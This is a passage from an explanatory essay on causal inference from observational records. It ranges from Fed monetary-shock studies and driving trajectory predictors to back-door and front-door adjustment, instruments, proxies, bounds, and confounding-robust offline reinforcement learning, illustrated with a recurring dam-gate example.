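The rate changes that remain after the correction are still human choices. Romer and Romer attribute them to influences such as the committee's theories about inflation, its concern over the exchange rate and possibly the chairman's hopes of reappointment. These influences move the rate but are not forecasts of prices, so they resemble the shop manager's fondness for the number nine. The correction adjusts only for recorded information, so it works only if the Greenbook contains nearly everything useful that the committee knew about the future.

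There is decent evidence that it did. Across 35 meetings, the committee members' own inflation forecasts differed from the staff's by an average of 0.25 percentage points. In *Comments on "A new measure of monetary shocks"*, Cochrane (2004) admitted that he had thought the Greenbook was a "staff-amusement exercise", but argued that it can stand in for all the Fed's information about the future.

### Does the Fed know something that others don't?

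The Greenbook shows what the Fed expected, but much of that expectation came from public statistics, and economists disagree about how much of it came from private information. Nakamura and Steinsson, in *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (2013, revised 2018), measured how interest-rate futures moved in the 30 minutes around each scheduled Fed announcement. Prices at the start of that window already reflect all public news, so the movement should capture only what the announcement added. Nakamura and Steinsson then compared these movements with monthly changes in professional forecasts of economic growth from 1995 to 2014.

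Growth forecasts rose after unexpected interest rate rises, whereas standard theory predicts that they would fall. The estimated slope of forecast changes on rate surprises was 1.01, with a standard error of 0.32. Nakamura and Steinsson concluded that forecasters treat a surprise rise as a sign that the Fed thinks the economy is strong. The Fed has little data that others lack, but it employs a large staff to interpret the data, so its reading may be worth following. In support of their conclusion, Nakamura and Steinsson found that surprise rises tended to occur when the Greenbook, the Fed's internal forecast, was more optimistic than private forecasts, and that the gap narrowed afterwards.

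Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, explain the same correlation without private information. They write the Fed's decision as

i = f(X) + ε

where i is the interest rate, X the state of the economy, f the Fed's rule and ε a departure from the rule. Markets can be surprised because of ε, or because the Fed sees a different X from everyone else, which is Nakamura and Steinsson's explanation. They can also be surprised because they have misjudged f. If the Fed responds to good economic news more strongly than markets expect, the news will produce a surprise rate rise and, in the same month, higher growth forecasts, even if no forecaster learns anything from the Fed.

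Eight meetings contributed most to the positive correlation. Four fell in months when the economy was plainly weakening, such as January 2008, and four when it was strengthening. When Bauer and Swanson added public news such as the monthly employment report to the regression, the relationship changed sign and agreed with standard theory. They also surveyed the 52 forecasters on the panel behind the data, and most said they either kept their forecasts unchanged after a Fed announcement or revised them in the conventional direction. The Greenbook and the private forecasts were also about equally accurate, although Nakamura and Steinsson had argued that the Fed and private forecasters could learn from each other without either being better overall.

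Anyone training a predictor on such records would need a different remedy under each explanation. If Bauer and Swanson are right, the missing variables are public, and adding the employment report and similar news would remove the bias. If Nakamura and Steinsson are right, public data will never be enough, and the analyst has to wait years for the Greenbook. The change of sign and the forecasters' own answers favour Bauer and Swanson for the period since 1995. Their evidence does not cover the 1970s, when much of the record that Romer and Romer had to correct was created.

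## How can one tell whether a trained predictor treats a choice as evidence?

An analyst can test whether a predictor treats a choice as evidence by changing the choice in its input, leaving the rest of the input alone, and checking whether its predictions about earlier facts change. Setting a choice can affect what happens afterwards, but not what was already settled, so if those predictions change, the predictor is treating the choice as evidence. Accuracy on held-out records does not show whether a predictor does this.

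Suppose the dam's log also records whether a school upstream closed early, which the head teacher decides in the morning, before the operator sets the gate. The school closes on 80% of stormy days and 5% of calm ones, or 20% of days overall. A predictor trained on this log gives a 57% chance that the school closed if the gate was opened that afternoon, and 7% if it stayed shut. Both figures are correct for someone using the gate's position to infer whether the school closed. But opening the gate can't affect a decision made that morning, so a predictor that treated opening or shutting the gate as an intervention would give 20% in both cases. The engineer can run this test without doing an experiment or knowing what the operator knew.

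### Predicting how other drivers will respond

Researchers have developed this test furthest for self-driving cars. A car's planning software needs to predict how other road users would respond to each manoeuvre it might make. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) phrases the query as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" The network receives the scene so far and the entire future path of one car, and predicts the paths of the others. In training, this future path is the one the car actually took in one of 19 million recorded scenarios. Including it reduced the average prediction error by about 10%.

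A planner instead generates several candidate paths, feeds each one to such a network in place of the recorded path, and picks the one with the best predicted result. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes the same switch between training and use.

The recorded path is an input that a human driver chooses over several seconds. For example, a driver entering a roundabout watches the car already in it and keeps accelerating only if that car slows down. The later part of the path therefore contains information about what the other car did earlier.

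Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argue in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that this makes conditional behaviour prediction risky for planning. They propose replacing it with interventional behaviour prediction, which forecasts the other cars' paths when the planner sets its own car's path.

They illustrate the difference with a simulated crossing. A human driver and a robot car are each 15 metres from the point where their paths meet. The human is travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5. At every step, the car that would arrive sooner has priority, and the other aims to stop at the crossing point. At these speeds, the human would arrive in 1.9 seconds and the robot in 3, so the robot would normally give way. Instead, it plans to accelerate hard, at 5 metres per second squared, until it reaches 10 metres per second.

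Tang and colleagues used 10,000 trials to calculate in two ways what the human driver would do over the next two seconds. For the conditional forecast, they assumed that people were driving both cars and calculated how the human driver behaves when the other car happens to follow the robot's plan. For the interventional forecast, they made the robot carry out the plan and let the human respond.

In the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot carries out the plan, the human sometimes doesn't yield, and some trials end in a collision. Humans who do yield start braking much later than the conditional forecast implies. A human driver in the robot's position would rarely accelerate like this unless the other car had already slowed, so the conditional forecast relies mostly on cases in which it had. Tang and colleagues compare this to assuming that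 the human knows the robot's plan in advance.

### Which part of the plan does the forecast use?

The earlier-facts test doesn't require running the same encounter twice, which is impossible on real roads. If a planner sets its car's path, the other cars' positions during the first two seconds cannot depend on what the planner's car does in the next four.

Tang and colleagues applied this test to Trajectron++, a leading predictor at the time, using nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded city driving. They split each six-second path into three two-second segments and measured how much each segment improved the forecast for the first two seconds only. To leave a segment out, they replaced it with predictions from a second copy of the network, trained without access to the car's future.

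The segments carry overlapping information, so the improvement from adding one depends on which others are already included. The *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among contributors, averages a segment's gain over the possible orders of adding the segments. With three segments, a segment's value is one third of its gain when added alone, plus one sixth of its gain when added to each of the other two separately, plus one third of its gain when added last. The three values sum to the total improvement from knowing the true path. In an interventional forecast, the second and third segments should each have a value of zero.

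Trajectron++ receives the car's future path in three ways. The first feeds in the path step by step as the forecast advances, which respects the order of events. The second is used only during training. The third summarises all six seconds of the path and feeds in the summary at the start. Tang and colleagues tested the network with and without the third. The table shows the average improvement in the forecast's log loss.

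| Segment of the car's path | Original network | Third route removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 seconds | 0.0636 | 0.0119 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 0.0192 | 0.0000 |
| 4 to 6 seconds | 0.0179 | 0.0001 |

In the original network, more than a third of the improvement came from parts of the path after the period being forecast. Two distance-based measures gave similar shares. The values varied widely between scenes, probably because most cars in ordinary traffic have little effect on each other.

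The test can miss leaks within a segment. If what the car does later in the first segment reveals what its neighbour did earlier in that segment, the test counts this as a legitimate contribution from the segment. This may partly explain why removing the third route also cut the first segment's value by four fifths. Shorter segments would catch more of these leaks, but the number of combinations to evaluate doubles with each extra segment.

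Tang and colleagues also compared the networks' accuracy over the whole forecast. Log loss was 1.86 for a version that never saw the car's future, 1.61 for the original network, which did, and 1.77 for the version without the third route. A benchmark that ranked them by log loss would thus have picked the original network, which fails the test. Tang and colleagues argue that this will always happen on logged data, because the recorded drivers were reacting to the traffic around them. The same gap in training loss favoured the operator's number at the dam. But the gap depends on the measure. In Tang and colleagues' results, the version without the third route tied with the original on average distance and was slightly better on final position.

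### What later driving predictors do

Many newer predictors build the forecast one step at a time, so each car can respond only to what the others have already done. In *MotionLM*, Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) compared this method with giving the same network the other car's full future. The step-by-step version improved a standard accuracy score by 3.7% over a forecast that ignored the other car's plan, and the full-future version improved it by 8.2%. The researchers attribute the extra accuracy largely to predictions that would make no sense as reactions. For example, in the recorded data, a car stopped behind another vehicle moves off when that vehicle does. A network given a self-driving car's plan to drive forward from this position may therefore predict that the vehicle in front will move too, which makes the plan look safe.

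*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) simulates the traffic around one car, with every other driver seeing only the current state of the traffic. The paper compares two plans for the car at a four-way stop, turning right or braking for five seconds. The predictions for the other cars are much the same for the first two seconds and diverge only when the car enters the junction under one of the plans.

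In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) get a similar result from an existing predictor, SMART, without retraining it. SMART generates all the cars' movements in half-second steps, and after each step the researchers replace their own car's generated movement with the planned one. They call this exact conditioning, but by Pearl's definition it is an intervention on the model, because it removes the factor for the car's own choices. Actual conditioning would also give more weight to runs in which a driver would have been likely to choose that plan, as in the first of the two calculations for the simulated crossing.

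In driving simulations where the other cars react, the planner scored 89.1 on 30 lane-change scenarios with these forecasts and 84.7 with forecasts that ignored the plan. On a broader set of difficult scenarios, switching forecasts made almost no difference.

One recent system works differently. In *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a network on the car's actual path over the next five seconds, combining all of it with the traffic's recent history. They test its accuracy on logged motorway driving, giving it only one point per second of the true path to show that a rough plan is enough. But even a rough path can leak information about the surrounding traffic. If a car is in the left lane four seconds from now, there was probably a gap for it to move into.

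Step-by-step forecasting guarantees a pass on the earlier-facts test, but Seff and colleagues acknowledge that observational data may contain unobserved confounders, which their method cannot remove. In the dam example, suppose a predictor forecasts the school's decision first, then receives the gate's position, then forecasts the flood. It gives a 20% chance of closure whatever the gate's position, so it passes. With the gate set open, it gives a flood risk of 39% if the school closed and 14% if it didn't, for a weighted average of 19.2%. That is better than 28.3%, but still twice the true 9.6%, because an open gate remains evidence of a storm even when the school's decision is known. Passing the test is therefore much weaker evidence than failing it.

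Researchers disagree about what to call such predictions. *Vid2World* (2025), which turns video generators into models that respond to actions, says that feeding in an action and amplifying its influence effectively performs an intervention. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues reply in general terms that feeding in an action does not by itself establish how the world would respond to an action nobody chose. The dam example supports Ma and colleagues, because amplifying the influence of the gate's position would also amplify its influence as evidence about the weather.

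*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gives evidence of the consequences in two models, Vista and GEM, that generate video of what a car will see next. For each of 100 dashcam scenes from just before real accidents, the researchers gave the models an opening frame and the path the car actually took. Both models often generated a future without the collision. In their training data, almost every risky encounter ended safely, partly because drivers act to avoid crashes.

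To remedy this, the researchers trained a new model on roughly equal amounts of routine and accident footage. This makes collisions easier to predict, but the accident clips were chosen because they ended in a crash, so the mixture doesn't show how often a given manoeuvre leads to one. They checked for false alarms on 150 safe clips and report a low rate.

### Scoring on randomised choices

A more direct test is to randomize the choice in some cases, keep those cases out of training, and score the predictor on them. If a coin flip decided the gate's position each morning, the predictor trained on the operator's log would have an average loss of 0.506 nats on those days, compared with 0.408 for one that gave the interventional values. On the log itself, the trained predictor did better, with a loss of 0.343 nats against 0.428. Unlike the earlier-facts test, this one would also expose the step-by-step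 predictor's 19.2%.

It needs enough randomised cases, and Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, work out how many for a closely related problem. They want to detect *outcome performativity*, which occurs when a prediction itself changes the outcome. For example, if a hospital predicts that a patient will die and offers palliative care instead of a cure, the prediction may contribute to the death. Comparing patients whose doctors made different predictions would not settle whether this happens, because doctors make the gloomier prediction for sicker patients. Gower-Winter and Krempl therefore assign the predictions at random and use a chi-squared test to compare the outcomes. If the outcome has probability a after one prediction and b after the other, the number of cases needed in each group is about

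N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

where 3.84 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The same arithmetic applies to any randomised yes-or-no choice. For the dam's true flood rates of 20% and 9.6%, it gives about 90 days in each gate position. At that size the expected result only just reaches the threshold, so the test would detect the difference about half the time. An 80% chance takes roughly twice as many days. If the rates were 20% and 19%, the formula would require about 12,000 days in each position, or 33 years. Gower-Winter and Krempl call cases like this, where the available sample is too small for the effect, regions of indistinguishability.

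In real data from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, which had randomised where recommended items appeared on its web page, the test detected an effect of position on clicks in the full data for men, but in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. It can also miss an effect if a prediction helps some people and harms others equally, because it compares averages.

A hold-out set is also limited to choices that someone was willing to randomise. Nobody will decide at random whether to drive into a junction. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) uses simulation instead. It replays each of 606 scenes 13 times, once with an expert driver's own manoeuvre and 12 times with a different one imposed for two and a half seconds.

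To check the data, they trained classifiers to predict the coming manoeuvre from the replayed history. This is the earlier-facts test in reverse, since a manoeuvre that can be predicted from the history is also evidence about that history. They don't claim to have measured exact causal effects, because the replays match only approximately and the results depend on how realistically the simulated traffic reacts.

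In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) also used matched simulations and found that two driving models' predictions for alternative actions did not match the simulated outcomes. However, they asked what would have happened in a particular recorded episode, and the models had not been shown how that episode continued. This missing information could cause a mismatch even in a model that did not treat the action as evidence.

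### Changing the choosers

If no lottery is possible, a change in the choosers' policy can sometimes substitute for one. The analyst trains the same kind of predictor on records from two groups of choosers and compares the forecasts. Schulam and Saria's simulated hospital was a test of this kind, as was the dam's change of operator, which cut the flood rate after opening from 28.3% to 13.8%. If the log names the operator, the analyst needs only one predictor and can change the name in the input to check whether the forecast changes.

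This test needs two policies that differ while everything else stays the same, which is hard to guarantee outside a simulation. If a new operator arrives at the same time as a new gate or a wetter decade, even a correct interventional forecast should change.

It can also miss a problem when the policies differ in a way that leaves the answer for one choice unchanged. Suppose the second operator is half as likely as the first to open the gate in any weather. Storms still make up 69% of the days with an open gate, so the flood rate after opening stays at 28.3%. But the flood rate with the gate shut rises from 7.0% to 14.5%, which reveals the problem. The analyst should therefore compare the answers for every choice. If both operators respond to storms in exactly the same way, comparing them will not reveal anything.

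### Looking inside the network

The analyst can also look for the private information in the network's internal activity. This requires some cases where that information is known, such as a year of the operator's weather reports, though the predictor need not have seen them. The analyst trains a simple readout to recover the weather from the network's activity, then changes only the gate's position in the input. If the readout's probability of a storm rises from 3% to 69%, the network is inferring the weather from the gate. The analyst can then overwrite the network's storm estimate, keeping the gate fixed, to see whether the flood forecast depends on that inference.

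*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied readouts and overwriting to several driving models, including SMART. The readouts predicted where a nearby vehicle would be on an eight-by-eight grid one to four seconds later. A readout might succeed simply because the answer is easy to work out from the input, so the researchers trained another on the raw input and counted only the difference between the two. The models' activity contained extra information about where other vehicles were going, though in near-collisions it often appeared too late. When the researchers corrected a wrong estimate about another vehicle, the plan they decoded for the model's own car generally became safer, which suggests that the models use these estimates.

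A storm estimate inside the network doesn't prove that the network treats the gate as evidence, because the estimate may come from the date or the river level, so the analyst has to vary the gate alone. Finding no estimate is also only weak evidence that the network doesn't treat the gate as evidence. The two-entry table from the dam's log contains nothing that represents the weather, yet it gives 28.3%. A larger network may store the information in a form that a simple readout cannot recover. A readout trained on storms will also miss anything else the operator knew, such as a request that morning to lower the reservoir for repairs.

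## Can the effect of setting a choice be computed from records alone?

Nobody can compute the gate's effect from the dam's original log alone, because the log also fits a valley where the operator opens the gate on a random 26% of days and opening it raises the risk of a flood from 7.0% to 28.3%. At the dam, opening the gate cuts the risk from 20% to 9.6%. Every statistic is the same in both logs, so even a longer log would not show which valley it came from. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) calls such cases observationally equivalent.

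*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proved that the dam example generalizes. Its causal hierarchy theorem concerns the three levels of seeing, doing and imagining. For a causal model picked at random, the probability that the facts at a lower level settle every question at a higher level is zero. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions. Whatever the true model, some other model generates identical records but predicts a different result for an intervention.

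In one of their examples, half the patients receive a treatment, half recover, and the records show no association between the two. The treatment may do nothing, in which case half would recover if everyone received it. But the same records would arise if a quarter of patients recovered only with the treatment and doctors never gave it to them. Then three quarters would recover if everyone received it.

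It helps to isolate what the dam's log lacks. Write q for the flood rate that opening the gate would have produced on the days when the operator kept it shut. Then

P(flood | do(open)) = P(open) · P(flood | open) + P(shut) · q

The log gives the first product, 736 floods in 10,000 days, or 7.4%. It contains no information about q, which is 3.0% at the dam and 28.3% in the other valley. Huang and colleagues use the same split for their simulated agents. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) proves that records cannot determine the effect of a series of choices if people sometimes choose otherwise. The proof changes what would have happened on those other occasions.

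To find q, an analyst has to add an assumption about how the records arose, and usually another column of data.

### Adjusting for recorded causes

The most common assumption is that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. If z stands for the recorded facts of a case, the *back-door formula* is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z) · P(y | x, z)

A back-door path in a causal graph connects the choice to the outcome and starts with an arrow pointing into the choice, like the path from the gate back to the storm and on to the flood. The facts in z must block all such paths and must not include anything the choice affects. For example, z can't include the reservoir's level in the evening, because opening the gate prevents floods partly by lowering it.

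Outcome regression is one way to apply the formula. The analyst trains a predictor on the choice and the recorded facts, runs it on every day in the log with the gate set open, and averages the predictions. If the log includes a weather column, this gives the correct 9.6%.

The other way is *inverse propensity weighting*, which weights each case in proportion to 1 / P(x | z), so that rare choices count for more. The operator opens the gate on 90% of stormy days and 10% of calm ones, so each stormy day with the gate open counts as 1.11 days and each calm day with the gate open counts as 10. The 720 floods on these stormy days then count as 800, and the 16 on these calm days count as 160. That makes 960 floods in a weighted total of 10,000 days, so the flood rate is again 9.6%. Weighting requires a model of how the operator sets the gate, rather than the model of how the river behaves that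 regression requires. Analysts often combine the two methods in an estimate that is right if either model is.

Both fail if z leaves out part of what the chooser knew. Suppose the log has no weather column but shows whether the school upstream closed early. Adjusting for the school closure gives a 19.2% chance of a flood with the gate set open, the same as the step-by-step predictor gave, and 10.0% with it set shut. This 9.2-point gap is less than half the gap in the raw log, but opening the gate still appears to cause floods.

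The formula also requires overlap, meaning that every choice sometimes occurs in every kind of recorded case. The clinic's records had no overlap for young patients, because none of them received the better treatment. Overlap can also be too thin to be useful. Because each calm day with an open gate counts ten times, chance variation among those 800 days dominates the weighted estimate. The effective sample size, a standard measure of this loss, is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It shows that the 2,600 days with an open gate are equivalent to about 1,200 equally weighted ones. If the operator opened the gate on 99% of stormy days and 1% of calm ones, there would be 2,060 such days, equivalent to about 125. If he always followed the rule, calculating the weights would require dividing by zero. A regression would still give an estimate for calm days with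 an open gate, but it would come entirely from the shape of the fitted curve.

Hospitals that follow guidelines closely come near to this. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained software on a Korean registry to choose drugs for stroke patients. When Rhee reweighted the physicians' choices to match the software's, the effective sample was 0.21% of the patients, far below the 10% that Rhee considers usable.

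Recording more facts makes it more plausible that nothing relevant is missing, but it also makes people's choices easier to predict and so reduces overlap. If two cases match on every recorded fact but people chose differently in them, the analyst has to ask why. A difference that came from a whim is harmless, but one that came from an unrecorded reason related to the outcome confounds the comparison.

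### Instrumental variables

An *instrument* is something that influences the choice but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose two shifts run the dam, and a lottery decides each day which is on duty. The first shift opens the gate on 85% of stormy days and never on calm ones. The second opens it on 95% of stormy days and 20% of calm ones. The second shift would open the gate on every day that the first would. Together they open it as often as the original operator did in each kind of weather, so the log looks the same as before, except that it now records which shift was on duty.

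The first shift opens the gate on 17% of its days, and the valley floods on 13.20% of them. The second opens it on 35% of its days, and the valley floods on 11.92%. Since the shifts face the same weather on average, the difference in floods must come from the difference in gate openings:

effect of opening = (11.92 − 13.20) / (0.35 − 0.17) = −7.1 percentage points

Without any record of the weather, the analyst has found that opening the gate prevents floods. But the true average fall over all days is 10.4 points. The estimate applies only to days on which the shift makes a difference to the gate, and 11% of those days are stormy, compared with 20% of all days. Economists call such an estimate a *local average treatment effect*. An engineer considering a standing order to open the gate needs the average over all days, which the analyst can't get from the shifts.

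The calculation also assumes that the second shift would open the gate whenever the first would. Any days when only the first shift would open it would count negatively in the average. The shifts must also affect floods only through the gate. If the second shift also cleared debris from the spillway, the estimate would include that benefit as an effect of the gate, and dividing by 0.18 would multiply the error more than fivefold. Rhee tried an instrument on the stroke registry and found it uninformative because it violated this condition.

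An instrument that only weakly affects the choice requires a lot of data. The same calculation that gave about 90 days in each gate position for a coin flip gives about 5,100 days for each shift when comparing the two shifts, or 28 years in total.

In 2017 a method called Deep IV extended the approach to neural networks. One network learns how the instrument and the recorded facts affect the choice, and a second learns to predict outcomes averaged over the possible choices, weighted by the first network's probabilities. The method assumes that unrecorded factors add to the outcome without changing the effect of the choice. That would be false at the dam, where opening the gate helps far more in a storm than on a calm day.

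### The front-door formula

Sometimes the records include a step between the choice and the outcome. Suppose the operator sends his order through a faulty relay that does the opposite of what he ordered on one day in ten, whatever the weather. The log now contains the order x, the gate's actual position m and the flood y. Floods follow 31.2% of orders to open and 6.6% of orders to shut. The *front-door formula* corrects these figures:

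P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(m | x) · [ Σ P(x′) · P(y | m, x′) ]

The outer sum runs over gate positions and the inner one over orders x′. For an open gate, the inner sum combines the flood rate when the operator ordered it open, 28.3%, with the rate when he ordered it shut and the relay opened it anyway, 3.0%. The second rate is q, which can be observed because the relay sometimes makes mistakes. Weighting the two rates by the shares of orders to open (26%) and to shut (74%) gives 9.6%. The same sum for a shut gate gives 20%. The outer sum then accounts for the relay's errors, so an order to open leads to a flood 10.6% of the time and an order to shut 19.0%.

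The formula requires that the order affects the valley only through the gate, and that nothing unrecorded affects both the order and the relay. If storms cut the relay's power, the formula fails. Few real choices pass through a recorded step that meets these conditions. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) aims to cover more cases, citing as motivation the effect of a mother's stress on her unborn child, which nobody may study by causing the stress.

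Both the back-door and the front-door formula follow from Pearl's *do-calculus*, three rules for rewriting a probability that contains do(x). The rules allow the analyst to drop an observation, exchange an intervention for an observation, or drop an intervention, each under conditions checked on the causal graph. As Liao and colleagues explain, the analyst applies the rules repeatedly until no do() remains, and can then compute the answer from records. The analyst has to supply the graph, and if it lacked an arrow that should run from the storm to the relay, the result would be wrong and the analyst could not tell from the algebra.

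### Proxies for private information

Adjusting for the school's decision was not enough, because that decision is only a rough indicator of the weather. A second rough indicator can correct for the errors in the first. *Proximal inference* applies this idea by using recorded traces of the private information, called proxies, in place of the information itself.

Suppose the log also records whether the ferry company cancelled its evening crossing. The company decides based on the weather alone, cancelling on 70% of stormy days and 10% of calm ones.

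| Gate | School | Ferry cancelled | Valley flooded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Closed early | 68.4% | 39.0% |
| Open | Normal hours | 29.3% | 14.2% |
| Shut | Closed early | 28.5% | 28.1% |
| Shut | Normal hours | 10.3% | 5.4% |

With the gate in a given position, the cancellation rate and the flood rate both rise linearly with the share of stormy days, so they also rise linearly with each other. When the gate is open, the flood rate rises by 0.633 percentage points for each additional point in the cancellation rate. On open-gate days, the ferry cancels 29.3% of its crossings and the flood rate is 14.2%. Over all days, the ferry cancels 22%. Following the open-gate line down to 22% cancellations gives a flood rate of 9.6%, which is the correct answer for setting the gate open. The shut-gate line gives a flood rate of 20% at the same cancellation rate. The analyst doesn't need to know which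 days were stormy, or even that the hidden variable is the weather.

In general, the analyst looks for a function h of the second proxy w and the choice x that satisfies

P(y | z, x) = Σ h(w, x) · P(w | z, x)

for every value of the first proxy z. Then P(y | do(x)) = Σ h(w, x) · P(w). At the dam, z is the school and w the ferry.

The school may influence the operator, but it must not affect floods except through the gate. The proxies must also be informative enough to distinguish all the relevant values of the hidden variable. Two yes-or-no proxies can correct for two kinds of weather but not three. If the operator also hears about landslides, which affect floods but neither the school nor the ferry, the correction will miss them. In medicine, *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests using indices of patients' other illnesses as proxies for frailty.

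### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

If the log has no usable column, the analyst can still report a range, because the unknown q must lie between 0 and 100%. With the gate set open, the flood rate is at least 7.4%. It is at most 81.4%, which is 7.4% plus the 74% of days on which the operator kept the gate shut. With the gate set shut, the same reasoning gives a range of 5.2% to 31.2%. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990.

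Each range is as wide as the share of days on which the operator made the other choice. Together they imply that opening the gate changes the risk by between −23.8 and +76.2 points. When the choice and outcome are both yes-or-no, the range for the effect is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so it is impossible to tell from the records alone whether the choice helps or harms. A modest assumption can narrow this range considerably.

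| Added assumption | Floods, gate set open | Floods, gate set shut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% to 81.4% | 5.2% to 31.2% |
| A lottery assigned the two shifts | 7.9% to 72.9% | 6.4% to 23.4% |
| Opening never causes a flood | 7.4% to 12.6% | 12.6% to 31.2% |

The last row adds an assumption from hydrology rather than more data. It assumes that an open gate can prevent floods but never cause them. A standing order to open the gate then cannot raise the flood rate above the 12.6% that occurred under the operator, and an order to shut it cannot lower the rate below 12.6%. This assumption excludes the valley in which opening the gate causes floods.

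*Sensitivity analysis* shows how the conclusion changes under different assumptions about the missing information. Suppose a day on which the operator chose to open the gate would be k times as likely to flood as a day on which he chose to keep it shut, if the gate were in the same position on both days. If k = 1, he knew nothing useful, and the raw figures of 28.3% and 7.0% are the effects of setting the gate. The estimated harm from opening it shrinks as k grows, reaches zero at about k = 4, and becomes a benefit beyond that. At the dam, k is about 9.4 with the gate open and 8.1 with it shut. The log doesn't contain k, but someone who knows how good the operator's weather reports are might be able to judge whether k is above or below 4.

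The *E-value*, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, condenses this into one number. It is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need to have with both the choice and the outcome to explain an association away. For an observed risk ratio R above 1, it equals R + √(R(R − 1)). In the dam's log, R is 4.03, so the E-value is 7.5. Storms exceed that value on both counts. They are about 26 times as common on days with an open gate as on days with a shut one, and they raise the risk of a flood at least sixteenfold. An analyst unaware of this might doubt that any hidden factor is so strong and conclude that opening the gate is dangerous. A high E-value is reassuring only if the people making the choices had no very good source of information.

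*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* recommends reporting results as ranges, for example that a treatment policy improves survival by 2 to 8% under plausible confounding. It recommends acting only if the lower end of the range is good enough.

### Learning what to do from confounded logs

Offline reinforcement learning trains software to make a series of decisions from a fixed log, without trying any actions itself. If the people in the log had private information, the software can learn to overrate their choices, as Huang and colleagues' agent did when it treated the corridor beside the lava as safe. To prevent this, several methods from 2025 and 2026 apply Manski's bounds at every step.

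*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) estimates the lowest value that each action could have. It uses the recorded result where the demonstrator (the expert who supplies the examples) took the action, and assumes the worst possible reward and next state where the demonstrator did something else. It then averages the two, weighted by how often the demonstrator takes the action in that state.

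They tested this on twelve Atari games in which the demonstrator saw the whole screen and the learner saw only part of it. In Pong, the demonstrator hits the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so a learner that cannot see the opponent overestimates how well central shots work. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, the new method averaged 1.04 and a standard learner trained on the same kind of data averaged 0.10. The new method beat the demonstrator in seven games.

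These results need qualifying because the learner could request fresh examples from the demonstrator throughout training rather than working from a fixed log. Li and colleagues also stopped training after a million steps, but a standard learner that plays for itself with the masked screen begins to improve after about three million. In Pong, the masked parts of the screen helped the demonstrator but weren't necessary for winning.

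Huang and colleagues' method also assumes the worst about actions the demonstrator didn't take. In the windy corridor, it reached the goal in 92% of attempts, always by the longer, safe route. The standard version of the same learner reached the goal in 51%. In a second maze, a shortcut crosses three patches of swamp, each with a 30% chance of trapping the agent. The standard learner always took the shortcut and succeeded 35% of the time, close to the expected rate of about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The new method took the detour and always succeeded.

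The method also needs records of failures by less expert agents, as examples of bad outcomes. If actions vary continuously, it also needs the assumption that similar actions have similar results, because the demonstrator almost never takes exactly the action in question. In a third task, a simulated four-legged robot had to avoid falling rocks, and the success rate rose from 63% to 82%. But for this task the researchers also trained the method on crossings they had forced when the demonstrator would have waited. Those crossings are experiments, so this result does not show what records alone can achieve.

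Assuming the worst works in the corridor because the demonstrator sometimes pauses there. Actions that the demonstrator takes only some of the time get a large penalty, and in these tasks the demonstrator hesitates in the dangerous places. The same rule works badly at the dam. The worst-case flood rate is 81.4% with the gate set open and 31.2% with it set shut, so a cautious learner would always keep it shut. The actual flood rate would then be 20%, which is within the guaranteed 31.2% but worse than the 12.6% the operator was already achieving.

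*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses proxies instead of bounds. Past and present observations of a patient serve as proxies for an unrecorded risk that the doctor knows about. In a simulated intensive-care unit, the resulting policy scored about 1.4% higher than one learned without the correction. The correction applies only to the rewards. The model of how patients' conditions change is still conditional on the doctor's choices, so it still reflects what the doctor knew. The proof also requires a one-to-one match between the values of the proxy and the values of the full hidden state. It does not cover the simulation, which has eight hidden states (four observable conditions, each with two levels of risk) but only four proxy values.

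The two approaches rely on opposite assumptions about how the private information changes. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos note that their method fails if the hidden factor changes independently at every step, because past observations then carry no information about its present value. Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues assume this independence in their guarantees. The wind in the corridor does change independently, but a Pong opponent's position carries over from one frame to the next, so the good Atari scores are evidence that the method can work even when its guarantee doesn't apply. In practice, private information such as a doctor's impression of a patient usually persists.

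Liao and colleagues combine instruments and proxies from several sources when no single data set is sufficient. For single decisions and simple linear models, they prove that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records, if the instruments and proxies meet the required conditions.

Records can also provide a starting point for software that will later learn by trial. In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) compute the highest value each situation could have and use it to guide a simulated robot's exploration. A poor estimate may slow the robot's learning but doesn't change which policy is best. They tested 18 settings in which the robot lacked some of the demonstrator's sensors, and scored each method relative to a robot that learned without guidance. Their method had a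 median score of 1.09 and a mean of 1.29. A robot with a memory but no guidance had a lower median, 0.89, but a higher mean, 1.93, because in some settings it did several times better than any other method. Memory probably helps in those settings because earlier readings substitute for the missing sensor.

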